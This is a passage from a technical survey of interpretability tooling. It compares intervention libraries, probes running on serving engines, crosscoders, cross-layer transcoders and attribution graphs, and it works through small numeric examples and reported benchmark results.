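In one example, Llama-3.1-8B receives the prompt "The truth is the". The getter reads the MLP neurons in layer 16 at the last token, the user's operation sets three of them to 10, and the setter returns them to the model. The model then outputs "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code in NNsight and six with PyTorch hooks.

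NNsight can save the graph as a JSON file. If the user adds `remote=True`, it sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded and lets many researchers share them. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, instead lets researchers run arbitrary code on a hosted model, which would make sharing a copy unsafe, so each user needs a separate one. In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay, and it was faster than running the model on a dedicated machine for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the compiler term when they note that baukit, another library, lacks an "intermediate representation" for working with remote models.

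Newer versions of NNsight extract the user's code, compile it and run it in a separate thread, but users write much the same code as before, a block that starts with `model.trace(...)` and reads or assigns to `.output`. This is some evidence for the tool builders' position, because the developers replaced the implementation without making users relearn the interface. But the interface does not give access to closed models. A company would have to host a service that offers the interface to its own models, and whether outside auditors should get that access is a separate question.

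Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, describe interventions with labelled fields instead of code. To replace the output of the MLP in layer 5, the user would write:

`{"layer": 5, "component": "mlp_output", "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention}`

The user then supplies the prompts, token positions and replacement values when running the model. Other intervention types add a vector, collect activations for a probe, or learn which direction to replace. Users can also combine interventions. In one demonstration, pyvene takes the activations at "language" in "The language of Spain is" and at "Italy" in "The capital of Italy is", and inserts both into a run on "The capital of Spain is". "Italian" then appears among the model's top five predictions.

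Colleagues can inspect or share such a description without reading the rest of the experiment's code. However, an operation the library lacks still needs its own Python class.

| Library | What happens to the original model | How users specify an intervention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 1 and 2 | Developers rewrite it | Functions attached to named hooks | The copy may differ, and new architectures arrive late |
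| TransformerLens 3 | It stays, inside an adapter | Functions attached to named hooks | Loading across several GPUs is unsettled |
| NNsight | It stays, under its original names | Python code in a tracing block | Names and return values vary by architecture |
| nnterp | It stays, under standard names | As in NNsight | Few fine-grained sites |
| pyvene | It stays, with hooks added | Labelled fields | New operations need separate code |

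These libraries compete less than the table suggests, since nnterp runs on top of NNsight and pyvene can too. Speed is also a poor reason to choose between them for local research. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B, TransformerLens, pyvene, baukit and NNsight all took between 0.33 and 0.36 seconds. Only the time to load the model differed much. The old version of TransformerLens took about 21 seconds and the others took 4.5 to 6, probably because TransformerLens had to convert the weights.

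### Reading models in live service

Research code usually runs models through HuggingFace, but companies that serve open models to users often run them through faster engines such as vLLM. A probe that works in research code may therefore not work on the deployed model it is supposed to monitor. This gap matters more now that companies have begun to use probes on live traffic. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) gives the example of Google, which has deployed probes that detect misuse of Gemini.

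Serving engines owe part of their speed to techniques that hide internal values or make them hard to identify. One is continuous batching, which puts tokens from many users' requests into a single tensor and changes the mixture at every step. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, gives the rule for working out which row belongs to whom. If the engine has already processed $c_j$ tokens of request $j$, and that request's rows in the current step start at row $r_j$, then

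$$\text{row } r_j + k \;\longrightarrow\; \text{request } j,\ \text{token position } c_j + k$$

Suppose one step contains the first four tokens of request A, followed by token 12 of request B and token 30 of request C. Counting rows and tokens from zero, B is in row 4. In the next step A needs only one row, for its token 4, so B moves to row 1. A probe that kept reading row 4 would read nothing, or another user's data if a new request had joined the batch.

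Two other techniques hide values altogether. With CUDA graphs, the engine records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it without returning to Python, so Python hooks don't run during replay. FlashAttention computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of attention weights.

Even a hook that runs can read the wrong value. In vLLM's version of Llama, a layer returns the MLP's output and a second tensor, which must be added together to get the residual stream. Someone used to HuggingFace's old tuples, where the first element was the residual stream, could easily mistake the MLP's output for it. Khatri's library, Undercurrent, does the addition and raises an error if it doesn't recognise the output format. Khatri also checked, using tiny random models, that the values it captures match HuggingFace's to within 0.1%. Reading the MLP output by mistake would give an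 error about as large as the value itself.

Users of Undercurrent list the values they want in a configuration file and attach a probe to each. A probe can run inline, where it may stop a response before the next token, or asynchronously, where it only observes. In one test, Khatri attached a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token. Throughput fell by 53% when the model had to wait for the probe. Without the wait, generation continued normally, but the probe missed about half the activations.

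OrigaMI, Blum and colleagues' system, avoids the problem with CUDA graphs by compiling the monitoring code into the recorded sequence. They first surveyed 20 interpretability methods and found that four choices could describe how each one connects to a model: whether it reads or writes, what condition triggers it, which part of a layer it uses, and which layers. For example, one method adds a refusal vector at later layers if it detects signs of a harmful request in the activation at layer 12. Eight kinds of location within a layer were enough for all 20 methods. This is encouraging for a common interface, though future methods may not fit.

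For attention weights, OrigaMI modifies FlashAttention so that it keeps only the weights above a threshold $\tau$. The weight on token $c$, whose raw score is $s_c$, is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

As the calculation moves through the blocks, the sum in the denominator can only grow, so a provisional weight can only fall. The system can therefore safely discard any weight below $\tau$. Because each row of weights sums to 1, at most $1/\tau$ of them can exceed the threshold. With $\tau = 0.05$, the limit is 20 per row, however long the text is.

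Two plugins add similar access to vLLM. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a configuration file to specify which values to capture or change, and it keeps CUDA graphs on by default. *vLLM-Lens*, from the UK AI Security Institute's code repository, covers only the residual stream but works on models spread over many GPUs. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples on the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs.

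| System | Test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| OrigaMI | Nine monitoring and steering methods on models of 8 to 123 billion parameters | 1.84% lower throughput on average |
| OrigaMI | Attention weights in Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% lower throughput |
| OrigaMI | SAEs at one layer | 2.6–9.1% more time per token |
| OrigaMI | SAEs at five layers | 13.5–42.8% more time per token |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream at one layer, all tokens, 30-billion-parameter model | About 20% slower |
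| Undercurrent | Up to eight probes on GPT-2, on a laptop CPU | Too small to separate from noise |
| vLLM Hook v1 | No published figure | "Small", according to Ko and colleagues |

The developers of each system ran their own tests, on different tasks and hardware, so the table doesn't rank them. Undercurrent's result is the least informative about real services. Eight probes at 0.16 milliseconds each add 1.28 milliseconds per token, only 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds GPT-2 took on the laptop. If a GPU took 10 milliseconds per token and the probes took as long as before, the overhead would be nearly 13%. Undercurrent's vLLM adapter also requires turning CUDA graphs off. Khatri makes no claim about its overhead on GPUs.

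Turning CUDA graphs off can greatly slow token generation. In tests by Blum and colleagues, steering a single layer increased the time per token by 1.2% with OrigaMI, 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, and they attribute the difference mainly to the loss of CUDA graphs. The slowdown probably comes more from the implementation than from the interface. The vLLM-Lens developers found their plugin 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version at the time, but a development version of NNsight matched it on one GPU.

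Models that need several GPUs bring a further difficulty, because the engine splits each layer's computation between them. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, applied the logit lens to such models. During generation, their system saves only the activations, and it converts them into token scores afterwards. For 1,500 tokens in a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes per number, this takes

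$$1{,}500 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 1.97 \text{ GB}$$

Saving a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would take about 31 GB. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the researchers' method produced 100 tokens in 4 seconds, compared with 166 seconds for an earlier tool that they adapted to run on several GPUs. Much of that 41-fold difference arose because the earlier tool ran the model again for every layer. The speeds reported for larger models deserve less weight, because the caption of the summary table still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measured results.

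### Portable tools and comparable findings

The main objection to this programme is that a common interface makes tools portable without making their findings comparable. For example, in their demonstration of pyvene, Wu and colleagues looked for the places where Pythia-6.9B represents gender, using prompts such as "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and token position. They also trained an intervention to find a single direction whose value, when swapped between two prompts, makes the model switch pronouns. This method found gender at far fewer places. Both methods used the same library, model and sites, but their results differ because the probe also detects gender where changing it doesn't affect the pronoun.

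Standard names may make different things look the same. The expression `layers_output[5]` works in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, but it refers to a point halfway through GPT-2 small's 12 layers and less than a fifth of the way through Llama's 32. A shared file format has the same limitation. One of vLLM Hook's example configuration files lists 41 important attention heads, by layer and number, for a model in IBM's Granite series. Another model could use the same format but would need a different list.

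Tool builders can reply that a common interface is necessary for comparing findings even if it isn't sufficient. If Wu and colleagues had run the probe in one library and the intervention in another, the disagreement might have come from a tuple, a rounding difference or altered weights. Since both ran in pyvene, those explanations are much less likely. An interface can also record what kind of result each tool produced. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a library for reward models, which developers use in training to score a model's answers. The library returns one type of object for observations and another for the effects of interventions, so that users are less likely to report an observed contribution as a cause. Seth and colleagues describe a shared record in CircuitKIT that stores the task, the model, the discovery algorithm and its settings, the scores, and whether the circuit consists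 of whole components or individual neurons.

This reply seems right about access. Tuple bugs and mismatched copies have nothing to do with the theory of neural networks, and researchers gain nothing by solving them separately. But there are now several common interfaces, and each names the value at layer 5 differently: `blocks.5.hook_out` in TransformerLens 3, `layers_output[5]` in nnterp, a `block_output` in pyvene and a `residual_stream` in Undercurrent. The main thing they share is HuggingFace's model code, whose developers, according to *nnterp*, put flexibility ahead of consistency.

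These interfaces also build in some theoretical assumptions. *reward-lens* needed its own library partly because TransformerLens's high-level functions were written as if every model ends by scoring a vocabulary of tokens, whereas a reward model ends with a score for the whole answer. Larson describes TransformerLens 3's support for Mamba, a family of models without attention, as a rough proof of concept. The addresses also rest on the assumption that layers and modules are useful places to look. They can locate any activation in a transformer, but they cannot identify a feature that spans several layers. Tools such as circuit-tracer, which has its own format for graphs of features, and Neuronpedia, a site for sharing features and their descriptions, therefore need a common definition of the units being studied as well as a common way to access model internals.

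## The case for features shared across layers

Some researchers want interpretability tools to share features as well as software. They train one dictionary on all of a network's layers so that a concept can keep the same feature number throughout. For example, GPT-2 small's panic feature has a different number in each of six SAEs, but would ideally have a single number in a shared dictionary.

### Crosscoders

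In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) illustrate the saving with a hypothetical example. Two features are present in five successive layers, and from the third layer on the model also combines them into a new feature. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, while a crosscoder would ideally need three. Most of the causal links between the 13 features would only connect a feature to its own copy in the next layer.

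A crosscoder adds up evidence from all the layers it covers to decide how active each feature is. It then reconstructs every layer from the same list of activations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{in}}\, h_\ell + b_{\text{in}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\text{out}}\, z + b^{\ell}_{\text{out}}$$

The loss has the same two parts as an SAE's, summed over layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \lVert w^{\ell}_i \rVert_2$$

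where $w^{\ell}_i$ is feature $i$'s decoder column for layer $\ell$.

Each crosscoder feature has a separate column for each layer, so its direction can change between layers while its index stays the same. The French feature in the earlier two-dimensional example pointed along (1, 0) in layer 5 and (0.6, 0.8) in layer 12. One crosscoder feature can store both directions, and with an activation of 2 it would reconstruct (2, 0) in layer 5 and (1.2, 1.6) in layer 12. The sparsity penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, the same as for two separate SAE features. But the concept takes up one dictionary entry instead of two, which leaves room for another feature.

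Lindsey and colleagues tested this by training a crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and comparing it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But each of its features has 18 encoder and 18 decoder vectors, so training one takes as much computation as training 18 SAE features. In large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was in describing the whole model at once. A feature present in ten layers counts once for the crosscoder and ten times for the SAEs, and by that count the crosscoder used far fewer active features for a given reconstruction error.

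Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong, though less than chance would predict. In a second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream before an MLP and reconstruct both it and the MLP's output. Many features appeared in both, but in different directions. The MLP seems to pass these features on in a new direction without otherwise changing them, which may explain the drift. These results come from a preliminary note, and the researchers did not systematically test whether people could interpret the features.

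The more recent *fmxcoders* casts doubt on how much of this sharing is real, reporting that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers. A feature's decoder columns have similar lengths at every layer, which makes it look shared, but on average only one or two layers determine whether it is active. Although one layer would be enough to read a concept that the model computes once and then carries forward, the features driven by one or two layers tend to detect surface patterns such as digits. Those that draw on several layers tend to detect concepts such as US states. Having the same number at every layer is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a concept the layers share.

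Crosscoders can also give two models a shared index of features. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. Four or five thousand features were exclusive to each model. The rest were shared, and almost all of those pointed in similar directions in both models. An auditor could use such an index to review only what fine-tuning had changed, but most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* and found that exclusive features tend to be active more often and to respond to several unrelated things.

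One variant represents a vector as a single entry from a learned codebook instead of a sum of features. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses this method, called vector quantisation, to connect a lower layer with a higher one. This is meant to collapse duplicate features in the residual stream into one entry. A single entry is easier to label and store than a weighted list, but it is a less efficient way to represent combinations. Ten independent yes-or-no properties have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, each of which would need its own entry, whereas a sparse dictionary needs only ten features.

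### From a cross-layer transcoder to a replacement model

Crosscoders trained on the residual stream show which features are present at each depth. To trace how one feature produces another, researchers need units that stand in for the network's computation, and for that purpose Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. If $h'_\ell$ is the stream that enters the MLP in layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ is that MLP's true output, then

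$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{in}}\, h'_\ell\big), \qquad \hat m_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{out}}\, z_k$$

JumpReLU leaves a value alone if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat m_\ell - m_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert w_{\ell,i} \rVert\, z_{\ell,i}\big)$$

where $w_{\ell,i}$ joins all of a feature's decoder columns into one vector. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

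Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest averaged 88 active features per token on the research model and 235 on Haiku, with normalised reconstruction errors of 11.5% and 21.7% respectively. Open versions exist for small language models, including two of the sizes in Gemma Scope 2. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to image models.

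A replacement model runs the network with every MLP's output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction, while attention works as usual. Errors accumulate because each layer receives inputs slightly different from those the transcoder was trained on. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. These cases were harder than average because they included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Per-layer transcoders did worse, and the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero did worse still.

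A compiler whose intermediate representation changed a program's output half the time would be useless. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which also builds replacement models out of neurons, argues that whether the whole replacement model preserves the original model's output matters more than reconstruction error, because the replacement should account for the behaviour by itself.

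Ameisen and colleagues do not rely on the replacement model for explanations. For each prompt they build a more exact version, the local replacement model, with two changes:

1. They record the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, and add this error back as a constant.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the denominators used in normalisation at their values from the original run.

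The result matches the original model's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the features are right. The changes are useful because they make the input to any feature a plain sum of contributions from earlier features.

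### A small attribution graph

An attribution graph displays those contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all linear paths from the source's decoder columns to the target's encoder, directly along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads.

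Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the model answers "Austin". A "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and writes to three layers. Its decoder columns there have dot products of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with the direction that raises the logit for Austin. The weight is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.5, and the edge is 4 × 1.5 = 6. With invented numbers for the other edges, the whole graph is:

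| Target | Incoming edges | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 3 from the token "Dallas", 1 from an early error | 4 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 2 from the token "capital" | 2 |
| "City" feature | 1 from the token "Dallas" | 1 |
| Logit for "Austin" | 6 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital", 0.5 from "city", 1.5 from a late error | 10 |

Real graphs are much larger, with up to millions of edges for a short prompt, so they need pruning. The algorithm first takes absolute values and divides each target's incoming edges by their total. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

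$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

In the example, "Texas" supplies 6/10 = 0.6 of the Austin logit, "say a capital" supplies 0.2, "city" 0.05 and the late error 0.15. "Dallas" supplies 3/4 of "Texas" and all of "city", so its influence on the logit is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.5. The token "capital" has an influence of 0.2, and the early error has an influence of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

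These seven influences add up to 1.85. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total. "Texas", "Dallas", "say a capital" and "capital" account for 1.5 of the 1.85, or 81%, so pruning removes the "city" feature and both errors. The remaining graph is easy to read. Dallas leads to Texas, Texas leads to Austin, and "capital" makes the model name a capital. But the reader can no longer see that part of the answer came from errors nobody can interpret.

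Two scores measure what the features leave out. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from tokens and not from errors, here 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The completeness score gives partial credit. It takes the non-error share of each target's inputs and weights it by the target's own influence, counting the output as 1:

$$\frac{0.85 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.05}{1.85} \approx 0.84$$

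For one real prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer transcoders did almost as well on completeness because most of the inputs to any one node are features. But their chains are longer, and each extra step adds error.

These graphs can reveal mechanisms that the output alone does not suggest. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one path estimates the approximate size of the sum and another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues set the features for the final 6 to the opposite of their normal values, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph, since the tens digit stayed the same and 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave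 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

### Graphs as a shared format

Several tools now use attribution graphs as a common format. In May 2025 Anthropic released a library for making them, along with a viewer on Neuronpedia (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library, described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), joins a language model and its transcoders into one `ReplacementModel` object, and a call to `attribute(model, prompt)` returns the graph as a matrix of edges. Users can prune the graph, label and group its nodes, and test them with interventions. They can then share the finished circuit as a link, because its web address stores the whole circuit, including the labels and groups.

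The library runs on existing interfaces, using TransformerLens by default and NNsight as an alternative. It accepts transcoders trained in any other library if a configuration file specifies where they read and write. Hanna and colleagues used it to reproduce the Dallas example in Gemma 2, with a prompt worded slightly differently from the one above. When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9% and that of "Sacramento" rose to 30%.

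Other developers now build on the format. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) mentions a physical scientist's tool that loads any Neuronpedia-compatible graph and looks for recurring wiring patterns, a technique from systems biology. The tool's author did not need to know how the transcoders were trained. An intermediate representation gives compilers the same division of labour.

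The format is shared, but the features recorded in it depend on the dictionary. In circuit-tracer, the instruction `(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)` sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5 at token position 3. With another set of transcoders for the same model, the number 3829 would refer to a different feature. Gemma 2 has two sets of cross-layer transcoders and one of per-layer transcoders, so two researchers can exchange graph files for the same model and prompt and find that their feature numbers all refer to different features.

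An attribution graph also describes one prompt, whereas a compiler's intermediate representation describes a program for every input. Ameisen and colleagues would like a wiring diagram that holds for all prompts, and a cross-layer transcoder defines one. The fixed weight between two features is the dot product of the later feature's encoder with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder columns for the layers in between. Many of the largest weights connect features that never seem to be active together, so they have no effect in practice. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes much of this interference, but it also makes some connections with tiny fixed weights prominent. The approach worked best in a narrow domain, where most connections made sense among the 2,931 features that are prominent when the 18-layer model adds two-digit numbers. Hanna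 and colleagues say it is still unknown how to combine graphs from many prompts into one account of a task.

### Automatic grouping of nodes

Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, and several of them often have nearly the same function. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Researchers therefore group related features by hand into supernodes, which may take an experienced person about two hours per prompt.

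*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automates this step. A language model writes four or five "probes", which are prompts that resemble the original but vary the concepts (they are unrelated to linear probes). Fixed rules then sort each feature by how it responds. A feature that always peaks on the word "Texas" is a Texas detector. One that peaks on "is" or "the" just before "capital" probably prepares the model to say "capital". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Every assignment depends on explicit thresholds, so a researcher can check or change it.

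For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-labelled version of the same graph used only 21 features in five supernodes and scored 0.70 and 0.30. To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for another state, such as Ohio, amplified the Dallas, Texas and Austin features, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. Intervening on random features from the same layers never worked, and intervening on the most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to meaning, worked for at most six states.

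| Kind of question | Successful swaps, automatic groups | Successful swaps, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The percentages somewhat overstate how often the method would work for a user with one attempt. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes, searched for a better strength where the first attempt failed, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. The comparison with random features is still fair because they got a similar search. All four kinds of question also ask for a fact that takes an intermediate step to reach, and it isn't clear what rules would suit a graph about refusal or deception.

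### Tracing a linear probe's signal

Attribution graphs normally explain an output token, so they are unreliable for studying anything the model represents but doesn't output. For example, a model given a report that quotes a toxic message may output "removed" as the next word. A graph for "removed" might not show how the model detected the toxicity.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, change the target of the graph to the score of a linear probe,

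$$S(h_\ell) = \theta^\top h_\ell$$

where $\theta$ is the direction that the probe uses to detect the concept. The score is linear in the residual stream, as a logit is, so the same edge formula applies and the graph shows which features made the probe respond. This lets a shared set of features connect two tools that otherwise give unrelated answers. The probe reports that a concept is present, and the graph reports where the signal came from.

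For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph for the probe and one for the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two. The results for toxicity in Gemma 2 were clear:

| Features removed | Average toxicity score | Prompts where the next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% |

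So recognising toxicity and choosing the next word depend on largely different features, at least for this model and concept. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe's own features lowered the truthfulness score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of cases. Removing the features common to both graphs lowered the score to 2.9. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the truthfulness probe's own features barely changed its score.

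Palit and colleagues also used the shape of the graphs to predict how accurate a probe would be at each layer. Predictions from 35 graph statistics had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true accuracies, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the average accuracy at each depth. Accurate probes tended to have graphs in which a few strong features accounted for most of the influence. However, the test held out combinations of concept and layer rather than whole concepts. A predictor trained on toxicity at layers 13 and 15 would easily predict the accuracy at layer 14, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for a concept missing from its training data.

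### Shortcuts the model does not take

The most serious doubt about cross-layer features is that they can skip steps the model really takes. Each feature can write to every later layer, which shortens the graphs but also makes these omissions possible. Suppose a model uses an early Copenhagen feature to activate a Denmark feature some layers later, which then affects the output. A cross-layer transcoder could represent both steps, or it could let the Copenhagen feature write the Denmark feature's effects directly into the later layers. With strongly active features, the tanh penalty is about $2\lambda$ for the faithful version and $\lambda$ for the shortcut, so training favours the shortcut whenever it reconstructs the activations about as well.

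*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model that computes Boolean functions by a known route, that a cross-layer transcoder can match the model's behaviour while hiding that route. The transcoder rewrote circuits with several steps as sums of one-step circuits, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. Ameisen and colleagues found something similar in their own model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. This simplification is useful if the later features only repeat the first, but the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph did not.

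Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, uses a one-layer model that computes an absolute value as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Even in this simple case, a transcoder can learn a different mechanism from the model's.

Defenders of the method answer that researchers should treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time in graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influences in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same small changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but agreement declined over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged badly.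 Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines, so switching to them would not solve the problem.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. With attention frozen, changing a feature almost has to produce the direct effects that the graph predicts, because both calculations use the same linear weights. The informative test is whether the effects continue from a second feature to a third. Ameisen and colleagues usually tested whole supernodes at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Their results support the broad outlines of the circuits much better than individual edges.

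### Attention, errors and inactive features

Freezing attention can leave the most important step out of a graph. In a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matched the current word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

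Researchers have started to fill this gap with sparse units for attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines such units, called Lorsa heads, with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovers the matching mechanism behind cases like "Aunt Sally". The model was too limited to show much else. Since April 2026, Neuronpedia has offered graphs with both kinds of unit for Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention node lists the features, and pairs of features, that caused it to attend from one position to another. Pairs are the natural unit because attention scores are products.

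Another approach is to simplify the model's attention before explaining it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 so that most attention connections have no effect. Accounting for 90% of the attribution on an average edge then takes 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. The time to compute a graph falls from several hours to several minutes. But the graphs describe the retrained model, so they don't help someone who has to audit the original.

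Reconstruction errors cause the most trouble on unusual prompts. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a scrambled mixture of capital and small letters, it refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Auditors are often interested in prompts like this one. Error nodes at least show how much is missing, unlike a list of SAE features. Larger dictionaries reduce the errors but require more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,844 hours.

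The graph also doesn't reveal wrong labels or features that matter because they are inactive. Even in arithmetic, where they could check every case, Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a feature as a general "sum ends in 5" feature when it was specific to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off, and it may hallucinate because these features are off when they should be on. A graph of active features omits them unless the researcher already suspects them, for example after comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin".

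## The case for causal models and programs as the common form

Two researchers whose dictionaries number features differently can still agree that a model adds two numbers before it adds a third. Some researchers therefore want tools to share a hypothesis about what the network computes, written as a causal model or a program. They treat neurons, attention heads, probe directions and SAE features as competing ways to locate the parts of that hypothesis in the network, and judge a tool by how well it locates them.

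### Swapping a partial sum

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the approach with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third:

$$S_1 = x + y, \qquad w = z, \qquad S_2 = S_1 + w$$

To test this, a researcher guesses that some site $L_1$ holds $S_1$ and performs an interchange intervention, which is activation patching combined with an exact prediction of the resulting output. The base input is 1, 2, 3, for which the network outputs 6. The source input is 4, 5, 6, for which the first partial sum is 9. If the researcher copies the activation at $L_1$ from the source run into the base run, the causal model predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should output 12 too.

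An answer of 12 rules out some alternatives, but this pair of inputs can't settle the matter. Moving any two of the three digits from source to base also gives 12. A source input of 4, 0, 9 separates the hypotheses:

| What $L_1$ holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 0, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ only | 9 | 9 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 7 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 10 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 15 |
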